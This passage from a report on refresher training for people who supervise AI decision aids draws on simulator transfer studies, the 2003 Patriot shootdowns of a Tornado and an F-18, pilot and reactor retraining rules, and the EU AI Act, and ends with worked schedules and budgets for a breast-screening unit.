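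This suggests using simulators and aircraft for different tasks instead of looking for a single ratio for replacing flying hours with simulator hours. But the results are pilots' opinions of a prototype, and the agency did not measure what anyone learned from it. The Royal Air Force nevertheless expected to increase its squadron pilots' simulator time from about 12 hours a year to 60, alongside 180 hours of flying.

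Colegrove and colleagues also used a survey. In 2008 the US Air Force asked its Air Combat Command for the best mix of live and simulated training. The command had no time for long-term studies, so the researchers asked 317 fighter and bomber aircrew how many training events of each kind a pilot needs. The answers averaged about two live flights for each simulator mission in units with good simulators, three in units with medium-quality ones and four in units with poor ones.

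The aircrew's preference for two flights to every simulator mission does not show how many flights one mission can replace. Colegrove and colleagues did not examine what would happen if units moved away from the totals that aircrew had suggested.

The survey reports excellent agreement between raters, with most coefficients for one fighter above 0.80. But these coefficients measure the reliability of the group's average rating, which rises with the number of raters. With 30 raters, the coefficient for the average could reach 0.80 even if the coefficient for a single rater were only about 0.12. Even strong agreement would not make the ratings correct, since pilots who had trained under the same system might share its assumptions. Training managers still acted on the survey and planned for simulators to make up 20 to 30% of required training.

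Stewart and colleagues describe a survey in which experienced Pave Low crew members compared new colleagues trained before and after the course added a full-mission simulator. Respondents rated the simulator-trained newcomers higher on almost everything except handling the aircraft. Those newcomers needed about 20 flying hours to qualify for combat, compared with at least 50 to 60 for the others. The two groups trained at different times, so other changes to the course may have contributed to the difference.

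### Realism of the equipment and realism of the aid

*Optimizing Simulation Fidelity for Cost-Effective Aviation Training* (Zais, Sowles and colleagues, 2024), a contractor's study for the US Army, separates physical realism, which is whether a simulator looks and feels like the real equipment, from functional realism, which is whether its systems respond as the real ones do. A simulator can have the first without the second. The study also describes cognitive realism, which covers the stress, decisions and awareness that the real task demands.

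Physical realism is often the most expensive kind, and some of it adds little. Zais and colleagues found that a vibrating seat may work as well as a full moving platform for many flying tasks, and cite research in which full motion helped with fewer than 5% of training tasks. *Transfer of Training from a Full Flight Simulator vs. a High Level* (2018) describes earlier experiments in which switching a simulator's motion on or off made no difference, even for manoeuvres that should in theory require it. This was true of both initial training and recurrent training, the regular practice that qualified pilots do.

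Schänk and colleagues describe a cheap alternative to copying the equipment. The French navy used ordinary PCs that reproduced the displays and switches of each ship's systems, with contracts to update the software when the equipment changed. A trainer for an AI aid could be equally simple. If a hospital has to choose between a copy of its reading room running last year's program and a laptop running the current one, it should choose the laptop for practising when to trust the aid. It would still need a suitable screen for practising reading images.

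Four features of the aid's behaviour matter most for that practice.

| Feature | What operators may learn if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Software version | The weak points of a version they no longer use |
| Error pattern | To check the wrong cases |
| Case mix | A false error rate, or nothing about the kinds of case they find hardest |
| Time pressure | A way of checking that takes too long on a real shift |

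An instructor can check whether the simulator's copy of the aid matches the one used at work by running the same hundred archived exams through both. If any scores differ, the simulator's copy is out of date or has different settings.

The aid's error pattern is harder to reproduce in a simulator. Errors that an instructor invents may be easier to spot than real ones, or may occur on images that the aid handles well. Recorded failures of the current version are better material, but they include only the failures that somebody noticed. Comparing the aid's output with later biopsies would find some of the others.

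Training needs frequent errors, but a realistic case mix contains few, so ordinary cases should follow the planted ones. Instructors also need to change the cases regularly. Schänk and colleagues warn that simulators become predictable and can teach inappropriate responses. Operators who recognise last year's exams would score well without checking anything.

### What a live exercise adds

A simulator can reproduce only the problems its designers know about. Real sensors wear out, suffer interference and produce odd combinations of faults, and the aid may respond to these in ways nobody has recorded. A radar crew that practises with its own radar in bad weather may discover a weakness in the aid that no instructor had thought to simulate. Live exercises therefore provide new cases for the simulator as well as testing the crew.

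Live exercises also test whether operators can act on a correct judgement. A radar operator may realise that a "hostile" label is wrong but be unable to reach the commander on a crowded radio channel. A plant operator may have to persuade a supervisor to ignore the software. Simulators can include colleagues and radios, but an exercise with the real team shows who answers, how long it takes and whether anyone knows who has authority to overrule the aid.

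Some of these problems are easier to create in a simulator. The British pilots thought aircraft were poor for practising under communications jamming, and the US aircrew said that simulators offered complex situations with large forces more readily. A plant manager is unlikely to disable several real sensors at once for training. Rare combinations of known faults are better practised in the simulator, and a live exercise can then test the simpler failures that are safe to stage.

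The consequences of a mistake are hard to reproduce in either a simulator or a live exercise. British officers told Schänk and colleagues that a simulator might lack the "fear factor" and let pilots become complacent about mistakes. A live exercise carries some real risk, but operators know that supervisors are there to prevent serious harm. An operator who calmly overrules the aid in an exercise might still hesitate when a mistake could kill someone.

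### Why these ratios don't predict retention

Most transfer ratios measure how quickly people first reach a standard. People usually relearn a skill faster than they learned it, so a refresher has less live time to save. Suppose an operator needed 20 live hours to qualify and would need 4 to requalify after a year away. At a ratio of 0.5 from initial training, 10 simulator hours should save 5 live hours, which is more than the operator needs in total. The incremental ratio would reach zero after far fewer simulator hours than in the original course.

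A ratio also doesn't measure how long the skill will last. Two courses could bring operators to the same standard with the same number of simulator and live hours, and so have the same ratio, yet their operators' skill could differ greatly six months later.

Zais and colleagues adjust the ratio for the stage of a pilot's career, multiplying it by 1.2 for initial training, 1.0 for advanced training and 0.8 for maintaining proficiency. If the original ratio were 0.5, a simulator hour would save 0.4 live hours in a refresher. These multipliers only illustrate the method, so the true saving could be higher or lower.

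Some military users set their refresher intervals without such a ratio. According to Schänk and colleagues, French navy fighter pilots who had not flown for 15 days used a simulator before their next flight. An analysis they cite suggested that anti-submarine qualifications for surface crews should last 60 days, while fleet standards generally allowed 90 to 180.

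## Accident investigations and official training rules

Until better experiments are available, employers can use accident reports and regulations. Investigators have traced how trained people came to act on a wrong output, and regulators have long set how often pilots and reactor operators must retrain. The main case in this section is the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot followed programmed rules and predates today's AI aids, so applying its lessons to them is an inference.

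### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry, describes how a Patriot missile crew shot down a friendly aircraft. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, picked it up on radar. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at them. They sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

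The label was wrong for several reasons. Patriot's computer identified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply. Its criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The aircraft's reply system had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. An unencrypted backup mode might have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and couldn't see the wider air picture.

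According to the board, Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The crew that fired on the Tornado was fully trained, but the training had concentrated on generic threats and not on false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq. The crew made a commission error by firing quickly, as their instructors had taught them. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

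### The F-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before it fired. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

In early April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The battalion's tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it approached the supposed target, detected no missile, and hit a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

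Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. This failure differed from the one that killed the Tornado's crew, because the director was trying to keep the decision open and lost control of it by misunderstanding what the order would do. Practice at spotting false tracks might have made the director more suspicious of the display, but only practice with the standby procedure, which was less than two weeks old, would have taught the director what "ready" meant in automatic mode.

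### What the inquiries concluded about training

The British board listed eight contributory factors, one of which was firing doctrine and crew training. None of the recommendations in its public summary concerns Patriot training, which was a US responsibility, but the board asked British liaison officers to follow up on American action. US Central Command put more weight on the aircraft. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

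The US Army's board of inquiry harshly criticised Patriot crew training. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) quotes the board's view that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The board objected that training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, blamed poor friend-or-foe identification, weak links between air-defence units, and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. Automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days in Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. At those numbers, a system that correctly identified about 99.98% of friendly flights, mislabelling one in 4,500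 as a missile, would still have produced as many false missile alerts as real ones.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, which meant changing the software and displays as well as the training. Hawley and colleagues quote an unclassified extract from the Board's full report that recommends scenarios that are confusing and contain "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues' own work for the Army led them to question how long crews trained.

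| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot control assistant (enlisted) | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28–40 months |

Israeli Patriot operators also had to pass periodic hands-on exams, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically. But Hawley and colleagues have no error rates for Israeli crews and don't claim that Israel or the air traffic service had found the right length of training. The comparison shows that US training was short, but not that a longer course would have saved the Tornado.

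None of these accounts reports how long the crews had gone without practice, so the Patriot case is evidence about the content of training rather than about forgetting. An annual refresher that repeated the original course would have again taught the crew to trust the system.

### What the Army changed

Hawley writes that after 2003 the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong and added oversight to the firing decision. Instructors added incidents like those in Iraq to the training, and taught crews how to query the system to confirm or reject its labels. But courses did not get much longer, and the Army still moved people out of these jobs before they were truly proficient, which limits refresher training because it can't restore a skill that operators never reached.

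Similar incidents still occurred in tests of Patriot software upgrades, particularly when events did not go as planned. Hawley gives no counts, so the new training may have made such incidents rarer. But he and his colleagues warned in 2006 that a surprise becomes routine once instructors add it to the syllabus, and that crews may then treat it as an isolated fault rather than an example of many possible faults.

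Training with planted errors may also become a rote drill if the instructor changes the cases every year but always plants the same two kinds of error. One safeguard would be to reserve some kinds of error for the test. Hawley and colleagues were unsure whether even well-prepared operators could learn to match their trust to each situation, and called for experiments.

### What an accident can and cannot prove

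An accident report can show that a particular failure is possible and what steps led to it, which makes it good material for training cases. The Tornado case involved a plausible label, a missing reply, a one-minute limit and no outside information. An instructor could recreate all four conditions in a simulator.

The accident figures do not show how often crews make such errors. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 Patriot engagements, or 18%. If those engagements were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 2% to 52%. The same two accidents amount to one per 20,500 sorties. The Defense Science Board points out that some 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and dividing by those observations would make the rate smaller still. Calculating the crews' error rate would require counting every false label, including those where the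 crew held fire, and near misses often go unrecorded.

The reports also cannot show that better training would have prevented the deaths, because no differently trained crew faced the same screen. The British board came closest when it judged that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed firing. Instructors could teach crews to wait, but crews that waited could die if the missile were real. The board also concluded that a working encrypted reply would have prevented the misclassification. Without that reply or a wider picture, even a crew practised in false alarms might have had no good reason to doubt the computer's classification.

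Hindsight makes training look more decisive than it was. In the F-18 case, the Army's board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, since the investigators already knew which track was false. He also has a stake in the interpretation, because he warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. But he claims only that specialists can predict the kinds of error automation will cause, and concedes that they are poor at predicting how many errors will occur or when.

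Other researchers draw a different lesson from the same events. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootings as one of four cases for a theory about flaws in how the military buys and develops software. Another case is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, in which ten sailors died. The Navy initially blamed the crew, and later investigations identified problems with the navigation software. Poor software and poor training can both contribute to the same accident, but correcting them requires different spending. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* describes an Army assessment that recommended both better control over the automation and more expert crews.

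### Pilots and reactor operators

Regulators of airlines and nuclear plants required refresher training without proof that a given refresher prevents accidents. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires an airline captain to pass a proficiency check every 12 months, and to complete either another check or an approved simulator course every six months. Other pilots have intervals of 12 and 24 months and can substitute simulator training for some checks. Recurrent training must also include certain hand-flown manoeuvres in a full flight simulator. One of these, flying with unreliable airspeed readings, is fairly similar to catching an aid's error. It is more similar than basic aircraft control, which the pilots in Casner's study had mostly retained.

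European airline pilots take an operator proficiency check every six months under the standard programme, and a line check on a normal flight every 12 months. The rule allows annual training to take place in a simulator, an aircraft or both. Official guidance adds the use of automation to the topics for crew training, but the basic rule doesn't mention over-reliance.

US reactor operators follow a requalification programme of up to 24 months under 10 CFR 55.59. They must pass a comprehensive written exam and an annual operating test, part of which normally takes place on a simulator. They must practise some control tasks every year and others every two years. The two-year tasks include responding to malfunctions of automatic systems that affect the nuclear reaction, but the rule has no provision on trusting automation too much.

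Both industries also have rules for people who have been away. A US airline pilot who has not made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days must do so before flying passengers again. A reactor operator must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. One who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under supervision before working alone again. A hospital could adopt a similar rule for radiologists returning from leave, but the 40 hours would need to include some cases where the AI's output is wrong, and routine work might not include any.

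These details reflect the rules as of 2025. A May 2025 presidential order required the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations within 18 months, so plant managers should check the current wording before copying the nuclear rules.

### Weapons and the EU AI Act

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, is much less specific. Its January 2023 version requires the armed services to establish training and review it periodically, so that operators and commanders understand a system's capabilities and limits in realistic conditions. That addresses the fault the inquiries found in Patriot training. But the directive lets the services decide how often each operator retrains and what counts as a pass. It also doesn't require a test of the person supervising the weapon equivalent to the rigorous testing it requires for the weapon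 itself.

The EU's AI Act covers most civilian uses. Article 4 originally required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of AI literacy. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that with a duty to take measures to support staff literacy, and added that companies need not guarantee a particular level for any individual. Lawmakers said the stricter version did not suit every company and burdened small ones. An employer could now comply by offering a course, even if it did not make anyone better at judging an aid's advice.

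Articles 14 and 26 apply to "high-risk" systems, and the 2026 regulation left both unchanged. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard their output. Article 26 requires organisations using them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how to measure that competence. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak target, since the Berlin students who received only a warning about the aid's failures still missed most of the first ones.

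The 2026 regulation postponed both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which would normally include a breast-screening aid. A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore use an older aid for years without having to comply with either article.

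Technical standards may eventually fill in some of the detail. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had been published by then, and it covers developers' quality management. The Act itself would not apply to a Patriot crew's system, because it excludes systems used solely for military or defence purposes. The exclusion appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text.

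### Where the intervals come from

| Rule | Fixed interval | Simulator required | Performance test | Mentions over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airline pilots | 6 to 24 months, depending on role | For some manoeuvres | Yes, with substitutes for some pilots | No |
| European airline pilots | 6 and 12 months | No, an aircraft is allowed | Yes | No, but guidance covers automation |
| US reactor operators | 12 and 24 months | Normally, for the operating test | Yes | No, but covers failed automatic controls |
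| US Directive 3000.09 | No | No | No | No, but covers system limits |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | No | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | No | No | No | No |

Only one article mentions over-reliance, and it sets no training intervals or tests. An employer who wants operators to stay calibrated in how much they rely on the aid would have to combine that article's approach with the rules that do set intervals and tests.

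None of these rules cites retention data as the basis for its interval. Regulators may have considered such data without saying so, but 6, 12 and 24 months look more like convenient calendar periods than measured limits. The intervals also suit people who practise most of their job between checks. A pilot lands every week and goes six months without practising only the rare emergencies, whereas an operator on leave practises no part of the job. In the pooled studies, people lost about 0.7 SD of accuracy after six months without practice.

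Aviation has gone furthest towards basing its training rules on evidence. Under the FAA's Advanced Qualification Program, an alternative to the standard rules, an airline starts with a training cycle of up to 24 months and can extend it to 36 if it shows the extension is warranted. Europe's evidence-based training programme varies how often pilots practise each topic, based largely on accident reports, flight data and training records. These sources show which problems pilots meet and handle badly, but they don't isolate how much skill a pilot loses in a given number of months. Organisations may also allow longer intervals than an analysis has suggested, as US fleets generally did for anti-submarine qualifications.

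## A refresher programme and its budget, worked through

Researchers have tested most parts of the refresher programme below separately, but nobody has tested them together on operators of AI aids, so the programme is a proposal. The example is a radiologist who uses a breast-screening aid, but a radar crew or a plant shift could follow the same plan with its own cases.

### The five parts

The operator does the first four parts in every simulator session and the fifth once a year.

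| Part | What the operator does | Evidence behind it | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening test | Reads ten cases with the aid, two with planted errors, before any instruction | Airlines test pilots this way, and first attempts show best how much skill people have kept | That it works for judging an aid's advice |
| Briefing | Learns what changed in the latest version and sees errors the aid made recently | Drivers forgot limits they never met, and an update that moved an AI's errors cost players money | That a briefing corrects the mental model |
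| Mixed cases | Reads 20 more cases with feedback on each, four with planted errors | Planted errors made students check more carefully | That the effect lasts for months |
| Practice without the aid | Reads five cases alone | Half an hour of practice roughly halved students' mistakes in starting a simulated plant | That reading images benefits in the same way |
| Live exercise | Works through a staged outage with the usual colleagues and equipment | Accident reports, and an experiment on teams after a long break | That a staged outage prepares people for a real one |

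The opening test comes from aviation, where it is called "First Look". The US rule on airlines' Advanced Qualification Program, as published in the eCFR, defines it as an assessment of chosen flight tasks "before any briefing, training, or practice" on them. It is meant to detect falling proficiency, due partly to the length of the interval between training sessions. An airline pilot writing in Plane & Pilot explains that instructors brief crews at length in the classroom on most simulator manoeuvres, but not on the first-look ones. If a briefing came before the opening test, a radiologist who had just heard that the aid misses tumours on blurred images would look hard at every blurred image, and the score would be a poor measure of proficiency over the previous three months.

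The briefing should come from the unit's own records. The pilot's airline uses safety reports from the company and the wider industry to plan each year's training. If crews have been missing altitude limits on a certain kind of arrival, next year's scenario includes that arrival. A hospital could collect cancers that the aid left unmarked, false marks that led to recalls, and old cases that the previous version got right and the new one gets wrong. The radiologist needs to see the images, because some users who were only told that a model had changed formed false ideas about how it had changed.

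The mixed cases have to include both missed alerts and wrong recommendations, because students in Berlin who practised on one kind of error got no better at catching the other. Two of each are planted, and the remaining 16 outputs are correct. The session has six errors in 30 aided cases, a rate of 20%, so ordinary cases should follow it. Radiologists will see hundreds of these in their normal work within days, but one who has just returned from leave should see some in the simulator first.

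Five cases without the aid in each of ten sessions make 50 cases a year. The equivalent for a plant operator would be one full start-up by hand. When reports show weak basic flying after automation fails, the pilot's airline similarly adds a short circuit flown without autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle.

### Individual practice before the live exercise

The annual live exercise is for problems with the team and the equipment. In *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2025) found that a little individual practice beforehand may help. They trained 81 students in teams of three on a simulated oil-rig disaster. In team missions, one student directed the rig workers, another the helicopters and the third the boats. Each student also practised running the whole rescue alone.

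The students returned after an average of 73 days. Teams whose members first did a ten-minute mission alone scored 199 points on their first team mission, down from 234 at the end of training. Teams that began with the team mission fell from 207 to 114. Individual scores dropped by about 54 points whether people worked alone first or as a team first.

The difference between the two sets of teams was about 1 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 1.84, and only ten teams started together. The students who started alone also had ten more minutes of practice before their team mission, during which they handled all three roles. A radar operator practising alone would probably rehearse only one role, which might help the team less. But a unit could copy the idea cheaply by holding a short individual session on the morning of the live exercise, so that the crew doesn't spend expensive exercise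 time remembering which screen shows what.

### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

Five opening tests contain ten planted errors and 40 correct outputs. That is enough to apply the standard suggested earlier, which was to catch at least nine of the ten errors and accept at least 36 of the 40 correct outputs. Suppose a radiologist's results after five sessions look like this:

| Aid's output | Cases | Handled correctly |
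|---|---|---|
| Missing mark on a visible cancer | 5 | 3 |
| False mark or wrong exam score | 5 | 5 |
| Correct output | 40 | 38 |

The radiologist was right in 46 of 50 cases, or 92%, but still fails because they caught only eight of the ten errors. Both of the errors they overlooked were missing marks, so the next session should contain more of those. The radiologist would have passed with the same score if they had caught all ten errors but rejected four correct outputs.

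Nobody should pass or fail based on the few errors in one session. The opening test must also stay separate from the practice that follows. The FAA's *AC 120-54A* (2006), a guide for airlines in the programme, distinguishes a validation, which an instructor may generally stop to teach, from an evaluation, which nobody may interrupt for training. The opening ten cases are an evaluation by that definition, so the radiologist gets no feedback until all ten are finished.

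The guide also covers written tests of systems knowledge for pilots qualifying on an aircraft. A score of 80% or more is acceptable once the pilot has corrected the wrong answers, while a pilot who scores lower must retrain and take a complete new test. A pilot who fails one module but scores at least 80% overall retrains and retests only on that module. A hospital could use the same scheme to test knowledge of the aid, with a separate module on the aid's limits. The 80% is a convention, though, and a radiologist who knows four of the aid's five weak points may still miss a cancer because of the fifth.

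Effort is worth recording too. Ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone (2022), in *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling*, tested military controllers on talking a pilot down by radar after the instrument landing system fails. One controller scored an acceptable 7 out of 10 but needed 31 radio instructions, against an average of 16. Similarly, a radiologist who still catches every error but takes twice as long over each exam will probably start to miss some on a busy day.

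### Setting the interval from test results

Ten Hove and colleagues used a design that any unit could copy. They tested five controllers in a simulator, gave extra training to those below standard, waited two to four months and tested them again. The average score was 7.0 both times, so a refresher schedule based on it would have missed two changes in how individuals handled complex traffic. One instructor's score fell from 7 to 5, below the required 6, and another's rose from 5 to 7.

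The data poorly fit the researchers' interpretation that novices lose skill quickly and experts slowly. The instructor whose score fell was the novice, but it fell from 7 in the first test, after 18 months without complex traffic, to 5 in the second, after only three and a half months without it. The expert had also gone 18 months without complex traffic before scoring 5. Five people are too few to settle the matter, and anyone can do badly in a single busy scenario.

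A larger unit could choose a first interval by testing different gaps, as Wijlens and colleagues did with novices at Delft. Suppose the unit randomly assigns 40 radiologists who have just met the standard to go one, two, four or six months without planted errors, with ten in each group. Each then takes the full 50-case test without a briefing. The results below are invented.

| Gap | Still met the standard |
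|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 of 10 |
| 2 months | 9 of 10 |
| 4 months | 7 of 10 |
| 6 months | 5 of 10 |

If the unit wants at least 90% of its radiologists to meet the standard at any time, it should start with a gap of two months or less. Nine out of ten is thin evidence, because the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. The unit should therefore keep adding results from later tests, counting only each person's first test after the gap. Radiologists with longer gaps may fall below the standard while still reading real exams, so the unit should have their work checked during the trial.

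A programme could also calculate a refresher interval for each person, though the result may be unreliable. Suppose a radiologist catches 19 of 20 planted errors at the end of one refresher and 17 of 20 at the start of the next, four months later. That is a loss of 10 percentage points, or 2.5 a month. If the standard is 80% and the new refresher brings the radiologist back to 95%, the 15-point margin would last six months at that rate.

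But the calculation depends on just two missed errors. The standard error of the difference is about 9 points, so the true loss could easily be zero, making the interval infinite, or 25 points, making it about ten weeks. A single person's results should therefore adjust the group's interval only a little at first. A unit might add a month after two clear passes in a row and halve the interval after a failure, though these rules of thumb have no experimental support.

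Airlines can change their intervals in this way only if they keep collecting data. The FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017) describes a programme that replaces fixed training hours with training to proficiency and lets airlines alter the content, equipment and timing. In return, an airline must document each departure from the usual rules and show that safety is at least equivalent. The FAA also expects an airline to correct its training before a decline in proficiency appears. For a hospital, that would mean acting when the average number of errors caught falls from 9.6 to 9.2, while everyone is still passing.

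### Events that call for an extra refresher

Some changes should prompt refresher training before the next scheduled session. The following triggers are an inference from the evidence on updates, time away and accidents, and no one has tested them as a set.

- **An absence longer than the interval.** The operator takes the 50-case test before the first real case, and then does whichever parts the results call for.
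- **A new version of the aid.** Before the switch, operators practise on archived cases that only the old version got right.
- **A new scanner, sensor or group of patients.** The unit checks the aid on recent cases with known outcomes, and operators practise on any new kinds of error.
- **An accident or near miss.** Everyone practises the sequence that led to it, with the details altered so that nobody can simply recognise the case.
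- **A sudden change in how often an operator agrees with the aid.** A jump from 88% to 99%, for example, is a good reason to bring the next test forward.

The extra refresher can be short if the trigger is narrow. An operator who passed last month's test needs only the briefing and the changed cases after an update, but someone returning from a year's leave needs all five parts.

### Scheduling by predicted skill loss

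Radiologists also have several skills to keep up, and each may fade at its own rate. Fighter pilots have the same problem, and their air forces require a fixed list of training missions every 12 months regardless of how well each pilot is doing. In *Optimisation of performance-based continuation training*, the Dutch and Norwegian defence researchers Svendsen, van der Pal and Fjærbu (2021) simulated a schedule based on predicted skill loss instead.

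They gave each of 20 skills a proficiency score, P, with a maximum of 1. Combat-ready pilots should stay above 0.9. Without practice the score falls in a straight line:

P = 1 − 0.1 × (weeks since full proficiency / R)

R is the number of weeks a pilot's skill level takes to drop from 1, the maximum, to 0.9. R averaged 6 weeks for managing the radar, 8 for emergencies, 13 for basic flying and 52 for refuelling in the air, and varied somewhat between pilots. Each training flight raised the level of each skill it used by 0.05 to 0.2, up to the maximum.

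Software then searched for the cheapest set of missions that covered every skill often enough, with at least half of the missions live. A skill that lasts six weeks needs practising 26 / 6, or about 4.3, times in half a year. Svendsen and colleagues multiplied that by 2.5, to about 11, because pilots can't all train exactly when their skills are about to lapse. Total flying rose by a much smaller factor, since one mission exercises many skills. The few missions that the software repeated beyond the minimum were cheap and covered many skills.

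The researchers simulated this programme for a squadron of 18 pilots over 100 years. The squadron took an average of 355 days to complete a year's training, so the plan only just fitted into the year. Most pilots were above 0.9 in any given skill most of the time. But when the researchers added up each pilot's days below 0.9 across all the skills, the total exceeded a year, so in principle a pilot could always have been below the standard in at least one skill.

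Much of the shortfall came from scheduling. No pilot could begin the next half-year's programme until everyone had finished the last one, so proficiency dropped around January and July while the fastest pilots waited. It also dropped after the four-week summer holiday. A hospital can avoid most of this by scheduling each radiologist separately and booking a session for the first days after a long holiday. Radiologists can also practise alone, whereas fighter pilots need others to fly with and against, so a hospital probably needs much less than 2.5 times the minimum.

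Svendsen and colleagues write that their figures aren't meant to describe a real training system and that they used a straight line for simplicity. The complex skills of experienced pilots may instead follow an S-shaped curve, holding up for a long time before dropping. If so, an experienced radiologist could pass several tests in a row and then fail badly, which is a reason not to lengthen intervals in big steps. The researchers refer to a NATO research group, HFM-292, for a fuller account of what affects retention, but add that little is known about how those factors combine in complex skills.

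The model is still useful for checking whether a plan is plausible. In it, an average session restores (0.05 + 0.1 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.12. For a skill with an R of six weeks, that equals seven weeks of loss. Pilots who practise the skill less often than every seven weeks lose more between sessions than they regain.

The standard can vary by person and time of year. Svendsen and colleagues suggest that an air force might sometimes let pilots' skills fade to 50% and restore them fully when it needs the pilots, if the total cost is lower. That could suit reserve staff who get weeks of notice, but not a radiologist who has to read real exams on Monday.

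### Forty operators and $320,000

Suppose a unit has 40 operators and $320,000 a year for refresher training, which is $8,000 each. A simulator session costs $400 per operator and includes six planted errors. A live day costs $4,000 per operator and involves ten decisions with the aid, which is wrong 5% of the time. These figures are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

Each operator can have two live days, 20 sessions, or one live day and 10 sessions. A live day produces 0.5 aid errors on average (10 × 0.05).

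| Plan for each operator | Expected aid errors met in a year | Longest gap between practices | Longest gap between live days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two live days | 1 | 26 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 20 sessions | 120 | 2.6 weeks | No live days |
| One live day and ten sessions | 60.5 | 5.2 weeks | 52 weeks |

The gaps assume an even spread over the year, with the live day in the mixed plan falling between two sessions.

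Two live days are a poor way to practise catching errors. Operators would meet an average of one error a year in training, but about 36% of them (0.95²⁰), or 14 out of 40, would meet none. The others would meet too few for the unit to score them reliably. If the work allowed it, a supervisor could raise the average to about five a year by planting two errors in each live day.

The choice between 20 sessions and the mixed plan is closer. At the average rate from the pooled studies of motor skills, lengthening the gap between sessions from 2.6 weeks to 5.2 would lower accuracy by about 0.05 SD, and lengthening it from 5.2 weeks to 26 would lower it by nearly 0.4 SD. By the fighter pilots' formula, a skill with an R of six weeks would fall to 0.96 after 2.6 weeks, 0.91 after 5.2 and 0.57 after 26. Both calculations use rates from other skills, but in both, the second ten sessions help much less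 than the first ten. For the price of the second ten, the mixed plan gives each operator a day with the real team and equipment, so it looks the best of the three.

### Charging for the simulator

The $400 price of a simulator session may cover only running costs. Suppose the unit also pays $120,000 a year to own the simulator, including maintenance and updates. That leaves $200,000, or $5,000 per operator. After one live day, $1,000 per operator remains, enough for 2.5 simulator sessions instead of ten.

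A unit with 200 operators and the same $8,000 a head has $1.6 million. The simulator takes $600 of each operator's share instead of $3,000, and one live day leaves enough for 8.5 sessions. For a unit with N operators, the number of sessions each is

(8,000 − 4,000 − 120,000 / N) / 400 = 10 − 300 / N

At 30 operators this comes to zero, so a unit of that size could own the simulator but not use it. Every row of the next table includes one live day. The last row is for a desktop case set, which consists of archived cases run on an ordinary computer with the current version of the aid. The set is assumed to cost $30,000 a year to prepare and update, plus $250 per session.

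| Arrangement | Sessions each | Expected errors met | Weeks between sessions | Full cost of a session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 operators, no ownership cost | 10 | 60.5 | 5.2 | $400 |
| 40 operators with their own simulator | 2.5 | 15.5 | 21 | $1,600 |
| 200 operators with one simulator | 8.5 | 51.5 | 6.1 | $471 |
| 40 operators with a desktop case set | 13 | 78.5 | 4 | $308 |

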